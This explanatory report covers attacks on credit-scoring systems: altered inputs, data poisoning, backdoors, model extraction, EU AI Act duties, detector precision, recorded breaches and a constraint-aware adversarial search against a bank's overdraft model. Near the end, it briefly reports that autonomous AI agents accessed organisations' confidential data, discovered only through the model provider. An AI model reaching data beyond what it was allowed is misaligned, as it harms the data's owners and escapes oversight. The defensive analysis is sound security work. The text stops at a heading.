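# Detecting outside cyber-attacks on credit-scoring data, models and scores

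## How credit scoring works and where an outsider can attack it

Credit scoring uses data about a person to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. A statistical or machine-learning model turns the data into a credit score, usually a number, which ranks applicants by that likelihood. Lenders use scores to approve or refuse applications and to set credit limits and interest rates. Landlords and phone companies use them too.

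An outsider who wants to change a lending decision can attack the data about applicants, the model, or the score it produces. Some outsiders instead want information, such as a copy of the model or whether a particular person once borrowed from a particular bank. Detecting attacks is harder than a detector's accuracy figures suggest, because attacked applications are rare and a lender learns whether a score was right only long afterwards, if ever.

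### The path of one application

Suppose an applicant asks a bank for €10,000. She fills in a form with her income, job, address and existing debts. The bank requests her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders. With her permission, it also reads several months of transactions from her current account. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list similar data: age, education, place of residence, income, payment behaviour and credit history. The applicant controls what she enters on the form, the bureau and the lenders that report to it control the file, and the bank that holds her account controls the transaction records.

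The bank's software then computes features, the model's input values. She earns €3,000 a month and pays €900 a month on existing debts, so her debt ratio is 0.30. Her bureau file shows one missed payment in the past year. The debt ratio must equal repayments divided by income. This is a domain constraint, a rule that every genuine record satisfies. If someone raises her recorded income to €3,600 and leaves the ratio at 0.30, the record breaks this rule, because 900 divided by 3,600 is 0.25.

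The features go into the model. The traditional kind is a logistic scorecard, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) describes such models as additive formulas over a few stable features, with income, debt ratio and payment history as its examples. In EBF's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), finance industry representatives named logistic regression and decision trees among the techniques behind most credit scores. Both texts argue for lighter regulation, so their stress on simplicity is no surprise, but scorecards of this type are old and common. A toy version with two features looks like this, where the odds are the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default:

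$$\ln(\text{odds}) = 4.4 - 4 \times \text{debt ratio} - 0.8 \times \text{missed payments}$$

For the applicant this gives 4.4 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 2.4, or odds of about 11 to 1, which is a default risk of roughly 8%. Lenders usually stretch the result onto a friendlier scale. If odds of 30 to 1 earn 600 points and every further 20 points double the odds, the conversion is

$$\text{score} = 501.9 + 28.85 \times \ln(\text{odds})$$

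and her score is 571.

Other lenders use a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the debt ratio exceeds 0.35. The score therefore moves in steps. A tiny change that crosses a threshold can shift it a lot, while a larger change between two thresholds may have no effect. A neural network passes the features through several layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions. It can capture combinations of features that a scorecard misses, but its weights don't show how a single feature affects the score.

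US law requires a lender that refuses an application to give its main reasons. This is easy with a scorecard, because the lender can calculate that the missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 0.8 × 28.85, or about 23 points. For tree ensembles and neural networks, lenders can use SHAP values, which divide a model's output among the input features that produced it. The reasons help honest applicants, but an outsider can also use them to learn something about how the model works.

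Suppose the bank approves scores of 590 and above. Its software refuses her at 571. If the missed payment had been deleted from her bureau file, the sum would have been 3.2 and the score 594, and she would have got the loan. Changing one entry in a database that the bank does not own can therefore reverse the bank's decision, even when every part of the bank's own system works correctly. An agency may also compute the score itself and share it with others who decide on a loan, a flat or a phone contract, as the European Commission notes. A false score at the agency can then cause several wrong decisions.

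Some time after the decision, the bank pairs the original features of each approved loan with its repayment record and fits a new model to the result. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the life of such systems into training and updating, deployment, and operation with monitoring and feedback. They stress that small manipulations can persist in this loop because the outputs of one round help to shape the data of the next.

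### Data, model and outputs as targets

The data target covers everything that feeds the model: the application form, the bureau file, the account transactions, the computed features and the stored repayment records. The model target is the finished formula, trees or network, together with the file and computer memory that hold it. The output target is the score, the reasons given with it and the message that carries the decision. The table lists the main attacks on each target, with an invented credit example.

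| Attack | Target | What the attacker does | Credit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Data | Changes an applicant's record so that the model gives a wrong score | An intruder deletes a missed payment from a bureau file, and 571 becomes 594 |
| Data poisoning | Data | Adds or changes training records so that the model learns something the attacker wants | An intruder marks one region's defaulted loans as repaid, and the next model favours that region |
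| Backdoor | Model | Hides a rule in the model that acts only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present | The model scores everyone normally except applicants with one odd combination of job code and loan amount, whom it always approves |
| Model tampering | Model | Changes the parameters, file or memory of a finished model after its approval | An intruder sets the weight on missed payments to zero |
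| Score alteration | Outputs | Replaces the score after the model has computed it | The scoring server sends 571, and the loan officer's screen shows 671 |
| Model extraction | Outputs | Sends the model queries and learns a copy from its answers | Someone requests thousands of online quotes for invented people and rebuilds the scorecard |
| Membership inference | Outputs | Works out from the outputs whether a person's record was in the training data | An outsider infers from a model's answers that a neighbour once had a loan with the bank |

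Researchers usually call an altered input an "adversarial example" and using one "evasion". Some of the categories overlap. For instance, a backdoor can enter through poisoned training data, which leaves strange records behind, or through direct tampering with the model, which leaves a model file that no longer matches the approved one. Extraction and membership inference change nothing in the system, so a lender can notice them only in the pattern of queries.

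How much an attacker can do to the data depends on which systems the attacker can reach. A mutable feature is an input value that the attacker can change. An applicant who lies can change stated income but not the bureau file, while an intruder inside the bureau can change the file but not stated income. An intruder who can write to the bank's own database of computed features can change every value there, and can adjust the debt ratio to match the new income so that the record satisfies every domain constraint. Much of the experimental literature assumes an attacker with only the applicant's more limited access. A detector that does well in such an experiment by spotting contradictions may do far worse against someone with deeper access.

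The research also leaves out attacks that bypass the model. Zeng and colleagues limited their survey to attacks on learning and inference, and excluded work on conventional computer security with no learning component. That limit is sensible for a survey of machine learning, but an intruder who can overwrite a score doesn't need to fool the model, and better defences against altered inputs won't stop them.

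### Who counts as a third party

A third-party attack comes from someone who is neither the lender nor an honest applicant and has no authority to change the system. One example is a criminal who breaks into a credit bureau. Another is a thief who applies for a loan in someone else's name, even though the thief only uses the ordinary application form.

An applicant who overstates her own income abuses her right to fill in the form, so she is not a third party. Her lie is only on the form, so the bank can check it against a payslip or her account transactions. An intruder may be able to change the bank's copy of those records.

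A dishonest employee is not a third party either. The employee has valid credentials, so controls that keep strangers out will not stop them, and the lender has to check whether anyone approved the change. An outsider who steals an employee's password is a third party, but the access log records the activity under the employee's name, so the lender may at first be unable to tell the two cases apart. An applicant who pays an intruder to clean up her bureau file gains from the change, but it counts as a third-party attack because the intruder has no authority to make it.

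Accidents can affect scores in much the same way as attacks. If a software update drops missed payments from a thousand files, scores rise just as they would if an intruder had deleted the records. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) shows that the Act distinguishes the two by intention, with unintended errors falling under its robustness rules and deliberate attacks under its cybersecurity rules. A monitor that detects only a jump in scores cannot establish intention, so someone has to investigate the cause.

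### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, names most of these attacks. It imposes its heavier duties only on systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58* explains that these systems are high-risk because scores determine whether people can get money, housing, electricity and telephone service, and because scoring systems may continue old patterns of discrimination by ethnic origin, gender, disability, age or sexual orientation, or create new ones. According to the European Commission, a system that assesses only companies, from their accounts, falls outside this class.

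The duty that concerns outside attackers is Article 15(5). In the official wording, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", where those parties act "by exploiting system vulnerabilities". The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks of these types:

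- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components that go into training
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs that someone designs to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

Nolte and colleagues explain that confidentiality attacks try to extract information about the training data or the model, so extraction and membership inference both count. "Model flaws" has no settled meaning in machine learning, and they suggest reading it as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit a weakness specific to AI. Plain score alteration is not on the list, but the general sentence about altering a system's outputs seems to cover it. Recital 76 of the AI Act also covers weaknesses in the underlying computer infrastructure.

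It is less clear whether Article 15(5) covers an applicant who lies. An applicant who merely inflates an income figure deceives the lender without exploiting a technical weakness, but one who probes the model for the exact figure that turns a refusal into an approval comes much closer to using an adversarial example in the Act's sense.

Article 15 imposes a duty to detect attacks but sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms. Nolte and colleagues read the word "appropriate" as an acknowledgement that complex models cannot resist every attack. They note that systems must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attackers, perhaps because a provider has less control over what outsiders do. They also argue that the law requires a separate assessment of each component, including the training data, the model and its inputs. On that reading,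 a bank could not satisfy Article 15 by protecting its model while leaving the database it reads from unprotected.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes credit scoring, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in service by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Neither that provision nor the recital that explains it mentions retraining, so it is unclear whether a lender that refits the same scorecard to new data every year would ever come under the rules. Other financial rules on computer security apply in the meantime.

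A larger gap is that the Act governs "AI systems", and a plain logistic scorecard may not be one. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This wording fits scorecards poorly, since they use logistic regression and do not speed it up, but the German Banking Industry Committee reads it as a clear exemption for traditional credit scoring. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a statement from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, holds that logistic regression is within the definition. *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a dispute between Commission departments over this point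 delayed the guidelines. The guidelines do not bind courts, and in April 2026 the German banks were worried that the EU's AI Office might reverse the exemption. If the exemption stands, two banks equally exposed to intruders could have different duties, depending on whether they score with a regression formula or a tree ensemble.

The European Commission's draft guidelines place systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud outside the high-risk class. They give forged documents and suspicious patterns in applicants' data as examples of what these systems look for. A tool that screens applications for signs of alteration would probably also fall outside the class, even if the scoring model used alongside it does not.

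### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of attacked cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. Whoever reads the alarms cares more about precision, which is the share of alarms that point to a real attack.

Suppose that a lender receives 100,000 applications and that attackers have altered 50 of them. A detector catches 90% of the altered ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It raises 45 correct alarms and misses 5 attacks. It also flags 1% of 99,950 honest applications, which is about 1,000. Of some 1,045 alarms, 45 are right, so the precision is about 4%. At twenty minutes per alarm, the staff would spend roughly 350 hours finding those 45. In general, if $a$ is the share of applications under attack, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate,

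$$\text{precision} = \frac{t \times a}{t \times a + f \times (1 - a)}$$

When $a$ is small, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. In the example, catching every attack would raise precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 31%. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag at most about one in 2,200 honest applications.

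Test results can therefore mislead. On a test set of 50,000 altered and 50,000 honest records, the same detector would raise 45,000 correct alarms and 500 false ones, a precision of 99%. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because in the lender's case a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.95% of the time. The 50 attacks are an assumption, and a real lender would seldom know the number. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs the attack to pass it, would also lower the 90% detection rate.

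Lenders can make alarms more reliable by requiring two detectors to agree. If each detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate cases, and their errors are unrelated, then about 80% of the alarms they both raise are correct, or roughly 40 true alarms for every 10 false ones. Unrelated errors are hard to achieve, though. Both detectors may flag a self-employed applicant for the same innocent reason, such as an irregular income, and then the second detector removes few of the false alarms.

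### Repayment records arrive late and with gaps

Lenders wait longer than many other users of machine learning to find out whether a prediction was right. They commonly treat a loan as defaulted once the borrower is about 90 days behind, and they watch a new loan for a year or more before they label it good. A mortgage can go bad after many years. If an attack pushes weak applicants over the cutoff, the first defaults appear months later, when the attacker may be gone.

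Even then, the defaults are easy to miss. If the bank approves 50,000 of its 100,000 applications and expects 4% of the borrowers to default, it expects 2,000 defaults. If all 50 attacked applications are approved and end in default, the total rises by about 48. Chance alone typically moves the total by around 44 a year, even if borrowers default independently of one another, and a change in the economy would move it much more.

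A bank has no repayment record for applicants it refuses. If an intruder lowers an honest person's score until the bank refuses her, there is no loan to show that the refusal was a mistake. The bank might notice a fall in its approval rate, or she might complain. Attacks that raise scores, by contrast, leave unpaid loans as evidence.

The same gap distorts retraining, because the new model learns only from people the old model accepted. Nolte and colleagues discuss this selection bias as a common problem of feedback loops. Article 15(4) of the Act requires providers to address such loops in systems that keep learning after release. Nolte and colleagues argue that a model with fixed parameters may need similar attention, because its decisions can change the population it scores. Some lenders fill the gap by estimating how refused applicants would have repaid, but if someone has tampered with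 the model that produces the estimate, the error passes into the next model. A sounder remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants below the cutoff and record whether they repay. This costs money in extra defaults, the results still take a year to arrive, and an intruder can falsify them by altering the repayment database.

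## Recorded intrusions into credit data and scoring services

Outsiders have repeatedly read credit scores, credit reports and identity documents without authorisation. There is much less public evidence that they have changed any. The best-documented large change to credit scores was an accident in 2022 at Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus. Organised fraudsters have put false histories into bureau files by reporting false information, without breaking in. The useful facts about each case for judging a detector are what the outsider reached, whether anything changed, how long the access lasted and who discovered it.

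### Scores that anyone could request from Experian

In 2021 Bill Demirkapi, a student at the Rochester Institute of Technology, was comparing student loans online when one lender's site offered to check his eligibility if he entered his name, address and date of birth. Krebs on Security, the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reported that the page's code called an application programming interface (API) belonging to Experian, another of the big three bureaus. The API let lenders' programs request FICO scores, a widely used brand of US credit score. Demirkapi found that it required no proof that a request came from a lender and accepted a meaningless placeholder as the date of birth, so a name and mailing address were enough to get a stranger's score.

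The interface also returned up to four risk factors, the reasons a score is not higher. As a test, the news site got a friend's permission and had Demirkapi look up the friend's score. He found the correct score, in the mid-700s, and risk factors that included too many accounts at consumer finance companies. He had already written a tool to automate the lookups, so someone with a similar tool and a list of addresses could have collected scores in bulk.

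The requests only read data, and the reports describe no way to change a score. The risk factors would have been little help in copying the scoring formula, because they came without the feature values used to calculate the score.

Nobody has published when the exposure began. It ended after the news site contacted Experian, which identified the lender's page and had the access disabled. Experian called it a single instance that had not compromised its own systems. Demirkapi suspected that hundreds or thousands of companies used the same interface, and he had withheld the lender's name so that Experian could not simply block one site.

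An outsider discovered the problem, although Experian apparently held the evidence. Security Boulevard's *Experian API Leaked Credit Scores* quotes Michael Isbitski of Salt Security, a security company, as saying that Experian found the student's activity in its logs only after it learned of the problem. Isbitski was relaying Experian's position. If he was right, the logs were good enough to reveal the activity, but nobody was searching them for this pattern, as query monitoring would. A handful of test lookups among ordinary lender requests might not deserve an alarm, however. Isbitski also said it was unclear whether anyone else had used the weakness.

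Stricter authentication would have fixed this flaw, but it would not have stopped an earlier theft at an Experian subsidiary, because the company took the thief for a legitimate customer. According to Krebs on Security, which broke the story in 2013, a Vietnamese hacker posed as a private investigator to the subsidiary, pulled consumer credit data automatically and sold it to identity thieves.

### Personal data stolen from Equifax and IDScan.net

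The 2017 data theft at Equifax has the fullest official record. The main accounts are *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), by the US House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and *Data Protection* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The intruders entered through the web portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit files, using a known flaw that Equifax had failed to patch. There they found unencrypted passwords that gave them access to 48 other databases. The committee counted about 9,000 queries, 265 of which returned personal data, and put the number of people affected at 148 million.

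The intruders at Equifax copied data, and the official reports describe the incident as a theft. Equifax said at the time that it had found no unauthorised activity in its core credit reporting databases.

The 2017 intrusion into Equifax lasted 76 days. Equifax had a device that decrypted network traffic and inspected it for signs of attack, but the device needed a valid digital certificate, and the certificate had expired. Traffic kept flowing without inspection. The House Oversight Committee says this went on for 19 months, while the Government Accountability Office says the certificate expired about ten months before the breach. When staff installed a new certificate on 29 July 2017, they noticed suspicious traffic almost at once.

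Equifax's own staff discovered the breach as soon as they repaired a broken detector. However accurate the detector was, it had been no use for the previous 76 days because it wasn't working. A lender that has seen no alarms for months may be safe, or its detector may have stopped working. It can check the detector by sending a harmless test case through the system and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

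The 2026 theft from IDScan.net involved identity documents. The Louisiana company checks these documents for car rental firms, entertainment venues, cannabis shops and others, and stores the scans in its cloud. It also has some connection to lenders. Pape (2026), in *Bank ID vendor traced to a dark web license sale*, reported that the company took down the web pages naming its bank and credit union integrations after the theft became public. The removal does not establish whether the thieves took scans of any bank's customers.

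At the end of August 2026, a new criminal service, Nexus, began selling scans of driver's licences. *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (Krebs, 2026) reported that the sellers claimed to hold more than 153 million licences from the United States and Canada, copied continuously for over a year. A blank search returned about 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each, or some 170 million documents, which fits the claim once other kinds of identity document are included.

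Krebs traced the source by comparing dates. His own scan was timestamped on a day in June 2025 when he had flown. He asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to look for their licences and found nine. All nine people had travelled on or near the date on their scans. Airports seemed to be the source until he noticed that the collection contained no passports and that some of the nine had shown their licences only at a Hertz rental desk. His mother's timestamp was seconds away from his, and they had handed their licences to the same Hertz clerk together. Another helper, the privacy researcher Zach Edwards, had not rented a car, but he had visited a cannabis shop that scanned his licence and belonged to a chain that used IDScan.net.

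IDScan learned of the theft from outsiders, including the FBI, on or around 1 September. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, cites the company's filing with the attorney general of Illinois for these details. According to the filing, the intruders had access between 1 April and 2 September 2026, about five months, which is much shorter than the sellers claimed. Krebs's timestamp from 2025 can't resolve this discrepancy, because it records when someone scanned the licence, and the thieves could have copied the image much later.

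The size of the breach is also uncertain. The filing gives an estimate of 13 to 15 million people, and Gonzales (2026), in *IDScan Breach Filing*, compares the lower figure with the 153 million records claimed by the sellers. If both figures are right, there are at least ten licence records per person. Repeat visits to the same shops might explain some of that. But IDScan.net says it has not seen the whole collection, and Whittaker notes that the company did not explain how it reached its estimate or say whether it has logs it could use for a count.

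Nothing suggests that the thieves altered the stored scans, which in Krebs's case included infrared and ultraviolet images of his licence. The danger for a lender is that someone will later use a stolen scan to apply for a loan. The name, birth date and licence number on such an application are genuine and agree with one another. The bureau file belongs to a real person with a real repayment history, so the record satisfies every domain constraint and the model gives the correct score for the person named. There is no altered input to detect, so the lender has to establish whether the applicant is that person.

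### The AI agents at CreditNirvana

CreditNirvana, a subsidiary of the Indian company Perfios, runs a debt collection platform for lenders. Its AI agents phone borrowers about overdue loans, and its software recommends the next step on each account. David (2026), in *AI Debt Collection Flaws*, describes two flaws that the independent researcher Eaton Zveare found in CreditNirvana's systems. The AI call centre kept a secret access key in web page code that every visitor's browser downloaded. The main platform's login service accepted any username the browser sent, without checking the proof of identity that should have come with it. Together, the flaws exposed 315,000 recorded calls and 6.6 million accounts, some with identity cards and full credit reports.

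In the published accounts, Zveare only read data, but the call centre flaw would have allowed more. Bureau of AI's *AI debt collection platform CreditNirvana exposed 6.6 million accounts* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, quotes a WIRED report that the flaw could "allow an attacker to manage AI agents within the platform" and direct their own campaigns. Such an attacker could presumably have used the lender's own agents to ring borrowers with false demands. Changes to payment records would matter more for scoring, because lenders train later models on those records. Neither account describes anyone making such a change.

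Zveare reported the flaws through CERT-In, India's national computer emergency team, on 30 May 2026. The company fixed both on 2 June, the day it heard of them, but Zveare estimates that they may have been present for years, so the quick repair is not evidence that they were detected quickly. David found no report that anyone else had used them. This is weak reassurance for the call centre, where the key served as the login. Genuine employees and intruders would have sent the same key, so their requests would have been indistinguishable in a log that recorded only the key.

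### The coding error that changed scores at Equifax

The best available substitute for an attack that changed credit scores is an accident at Equifax. *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, a summary by the US regulator the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), says that Equifax introduced "test code" into a live scoring-model server. Equifax's *Credit Scores* dates the error from 17 March to 6 April 2022. During those three weeks, the company sold lenders some wrong scores and some wrong credit attributes, which are features that a credit bureau computes from a person's file.

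National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) reported that about 12% of scores may have been affected, citing an unnamed source. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 consumers saw a shift of 25 points or more. On the toy scorecard described earlier, 25 points is slightly more than the points lost for one missed payment. A drop of that size would raise the default risk assigned to the applicant with 571 points from about 8% to about 18%. Equifax's scores use other scales, so this comparison is only a rough illustration.

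The number of people with smaller shifts is less clear. KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*, a CNN report, described wrong scores for millions and said some borrowers may have been wrongly refused. Singhal (2022), in *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*, quoted a company statement that the "vast majority" of scores had not shifted. The statements on Equifax's website say only "the majority", which could in theory mean that almost half of the scores were wrong.

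Equifax fixed the error after three weeks, but its public statements don't explain who noticed it or whether a monitor raised an alarm. Equifax was telling lenders by 27 May, 51 days after the fix, and the error became widely known only on 2 August, 118 days after the fix. Until Equifax told them, lenders could have learned of the problem only by spotting the shift in their own data.

The CFPB (2025) found in its consent order that Equifax had failed to maintain reasonable procedures to ensure accurate information. The $15 million penalty also covers other failings, including how Equifax handled consumers' disputes, so it can't be treated as the penalty for the scoring error alone.

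An attack would probably be much harder to notice than the Equifax error. If all the affected scores, 12% of the total, had fallen by 25 points, the average score would have dropped by 3 points, which a lender monitoring its score distribution could see across many thousands of applicants. If an intruder raised 50 scores out of 100,000 by 100 points each, the average would rise by only 0.05 points. The engineers at Equifax also had a recent software change to suspect, and nobody was trying to hide it from them.

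### False histories in credit files

Criminals have corrupted credit files on a large scale. In *Eighteen People Charged in International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam* (2013), the US Attorney's Office for New Jersey described a group that invented more than 7,000 people and created false documents and credit profiles for them. The group then gave the credit bureaus false information that made these people look creditworthy, and the bureaus added it to their files. The group used the resulting reports to obtain tens of thousands of credit cards, borrowed as much as it could and did not repay. Several defendants later pleaded guilty.

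The group changed the bureaus' data by adding to it. This counts as a third-party attack, but the members needed no access to a bureau's computers, so controls that look for intruders would have missed them. To detect the scheme, a bureau would have had to question the source of the information, for instance by asking why so many people with excellent records had no trace of a life before those records began. The prosecutors credited the FBI and other agencies with the investigation.

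Such files can also bias models trained later. They pair false, spotless credit histories with real defaults, so a model trained on them will give slightly less weight to good histories and score honest borrowers who have them slightly lower. With 7,000 false people among the many millions whom the bureaus cover, the effect on a national model would be tiny, but it could be larger for a lender that the group had targeted.

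Advertisements offering to break into a bureau and rewrite a real person's file are easier to find than evidence that anyone has done it. Under the Krebs on Security article about Experian, a commenter writes that a "very great hacker" had "upgraded my credit score" and gives an email address. The comment reads like an advertisement and offers no proof. A buyer who gets nothing for the money is unlikely to go to the police.

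### The story of a poisoned fraud model

In *Artificial intelligence and cybersecurity in banking sector*, Kovačević, Radenković and Nikolić (2024) claim that attackers poisoned the training data of a financial institution's fraud detection system, which then approved fraudulent transactions as legitimate. They make the claim twice in almost the same words, but name no institution, country or year and cite no source.

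The second statement comes straight after a scenario, labelled hypothetical, in which an attacker poisons a model that detects security breaches. The fraud story may also have begun as a hypothetical and later been retold as fact, though that is a guess. Unless a primary source turns up, such as a court record, a regulator's finding or the institution's own account, the story can't count as a recorded incident or support any estimate of how often poisoning happens. Even if the story is true, it concerns fraud detection, where a customer may dispute a bad payment within days, much sooner than a bad loan shows up as a default.

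### Why alterations rarely reach the public record

Thefts become public in several ways. The thieves may advertise the data, as the sellers of the licence scans did when they offered Krebs's own licence as a free sample. The law also often requires the victim to tell regulators and customers, as in the recent case of Heights Finance, a US lender. TechRadar's *Loan company breach sees nearly 750,000 users have financial info, SSNs leaked* reported in August 2026 that intruders had taken its customers' financial details and Social Security numbers through a compromised cloud platform. Even a published notice can be hard to find. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, found that IDScan.net's first notice instructed search engines not to list it.

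Someone who has secretly raised a score has no reason to disclose it. US disclosure laws mostly concern the theft of personal data. The EU's data protection law also treats unauthorised alteration as a breach, but a lender can report only the alterations it has found. Security researchers add to the imbalance because exposure is safer to demonstrate than alteration. Demirkapi looked up a consenting friend to show that scores were exposed. To prove in the same way that an outsider can change a score, a researcher would have to falsify a live credit record and risk prosecution.

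Differences in detection and disclosure could distort the record. Suppose 100 thefts and 100 alterations of data take place. Victims notice 60% of the thefts and disclose 90% of those, but they notice only 10% of the alterations and disclose 30% of those. The public then hears of 54 thefts and 3 alterations, although the two were equally common. The true rates of detection and disclosure are unknown, so alterations could be either rare or common even though few are reported.

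Recorded durations have a similar flaw. Investigators can measure how long an intrusion lasted only after someone finds it, so the 76 days at Equifax and the five months at IDScan.net come from intrusions that ended, and the longest ones may still be going on.

Discovery often depends on somebody outside the victim's organisation. A student, a journalist's source and an independent researcher exposed the problems at Experian, IDScan.net and CreditNirvana, and none of the accounts credits a detector that examined a model's inputs or scores. Outside the credit industry, The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) reported that autonomous AI agents had accessed organisations' confidential data, and that the organisations learned of it only because the provider of the AI model told them. Most intruders have no such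 provider to report them.

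## Experiments on detecting altered inputs at the moment of scoring

The evidence about detectors that examine a model's inputs comes from experiments in which researchers alter records, feed them to a model, and count how many alterations succeed or how many a detector flags. The results depend heavily on the method of alteration. The same detector can catch nearly every record from one attack and almost none from another. Most of the studies below did not test attackers who designed their alterations to get past the detector.

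### Attacks on a working overdraft model

The experiment closest to a real lender used the overdraft model of BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. The model decides whether to allow a payment that would push a customer's account below zero. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, worked with the bank to test it. They were concerned that a malicious third party could change the requested amount and the customer's profile so that the model approves overdrafts it should refuse. Staff review the requests the model refuses and can overrule it, but the system approves the others automatically, so no one checks a false approval before the money leaves.

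The researchers had 400,000 past requests, each labeled by whether the customer repaid on time or probably would have. The bank had trained the model on 275,000 of them and kept the other 125,000 for testing. Each request had 46 features from about a dozen sources. The model was a random forest of 500 decision trees, each up to eight levels deep. In a random forest, each tree learns from a random part of the data, and the trees vote on the result. The model classified 80% of the test requests correctly.

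The study treated only 16 of the 46 features as mutable. The other 30 included values that the bank computes from a customer's history. This is a better model of an attack by a customer, or by a thief who has taken over a customer's account, than of one by an intruder inside the bank's database. Such an intruder might be able to change all 46, so the study probably understates what the intruder could do.

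The researchers first tried three published attacks. One changes feature values until enough of the forest's trees change their votes. The other two work only on smooth models, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the forest and altered records to fool the network. The three attacks flipped 75%, 17% and 80% of decisions. However, every altered record broke at least one domain constraint, so they put the real success rate of all three attacks at zero.

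They then wrote a program that searches for altered records that satisfy the constraints. It starts from a genuine refused request and creates 40 variants by changing the mutable features at random. It keeps the better half, recombines and changes those to make new variants, and repeats this 10,000 times. A variant is better if it satisfies more of the constraints, is for a larger overdraft, is closer to approval and differs less from the original. The researchers ran the program on 4,000 requests that the model had rightly refused. It succeeded with 8.45% of them, about 340, and produced more than 13,000 altered requests for over 1,000 currency units that satisfied every constraint and were approved.

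A success rate of 8.45% is low, but an attacker with access to many accounts needs only about 12 of them to expect one success. The 4,000 searches took about 24 days on roughly six processor cores, or around 100 minutes per successful starting point. The program could also read the model's predicted probability for every variant, which many outsiders could not do. With 40 variants and 10,000 rounds, a single search can need up to 400,000 of these probabilities. An outsider without a copy of the model would have to obtain them through live requests, and that many strange overdraft requests would be hard to hide.

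### What a constraint check can catch

A constraint check tests each incoming record against the rules that genuine records satisfy. In the overdraft experiment, such a check would have stopped every record from the three published attacks and none of the 13,000 records from the constraint-aware search.

The toy scorecard from earlier illustrates the difference. The applicant scores 571 and needs 590. The table shows her genuine record and three altered versions that would each get her the loan.

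| Record | Monthly income | Monthly repayments | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Score | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | €3,000 | €900 | 0.30 | 1 | 571 | Passes |
| Ratio changed alone | €3,000 | €900 | 0.13 | 1 | 591 | Fails, because 900 / 3,000 is 0.30 |
| Fraction of a missed payment | €3,000 | €900 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 591 | Fails, because a count must be a whole number |
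| Ratio and repayments changed together | €3,000 | €390 | 0.13 | 1 | 591 | Passes |

An attack that treats every feature as a continuous number can easily produce absurd-looking records like the one with 0.15 missed payments. The last record passes because the attacker knew the rule and changed two values to match.

A rule that every genuine record satisfies causes no false alarms, which is very valuable when attacks are rare. In real data, though, genuine records can break a rule because of rounding, or because one system updated its figures before another did, so a lender can allow some tolerance. If the check accepts a debt ratio that is off by up to 0.01, an attacker can use that margin to gain only about one point on the toy scorecard.

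To catch the last record in the table, the lender needs a source that the intruder hasn't changed. If the intruder altered only the bank's copy, a fresh bureau file would still show repayments of €900. If the intruder altered the bureau file, the applicant's account transactions might still show the payments. Ghamizi and colleagues did not test such comparisons. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from publishing the bank's features and rules, so other lenders have to work out their own.

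### Retraining the overdraft model

The researchers also tried adversarial training on the overdraft model. They retrained it on 4,000 of the successful altered requests with the correct label, "refuse". They then ran the search again from 4,000 new starting points and found no valid alteration, so the search's true success rate is probably below 0.1%, compared with 8.45% before retraining.

This is a strong result against one particular attack. A longer search, or one that could change more than 16 features, might still succeed. Ghamizi and colleagues also don't report how accurate the retrained model was on honest requests, so we can't tell whether it became harder to fool simply by refusing more people.

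They suggested using the retrained model as a detector. The bank would run it alongside the original, and a request that the original approves and the retrained model refuses would probably be an altered one. The study gives no false-positive rate for this alarm. The bank's model had processed 400,000 requests in 30 months, or about 13,300 a month. If the two models disagreed in this way on 1% of honest requests, staff would get around 133 false alarms a month. The original model was wrong on a fifth of the test requests, so the two models could often disagree on honest ones.

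### Asking for proof of the features that matter

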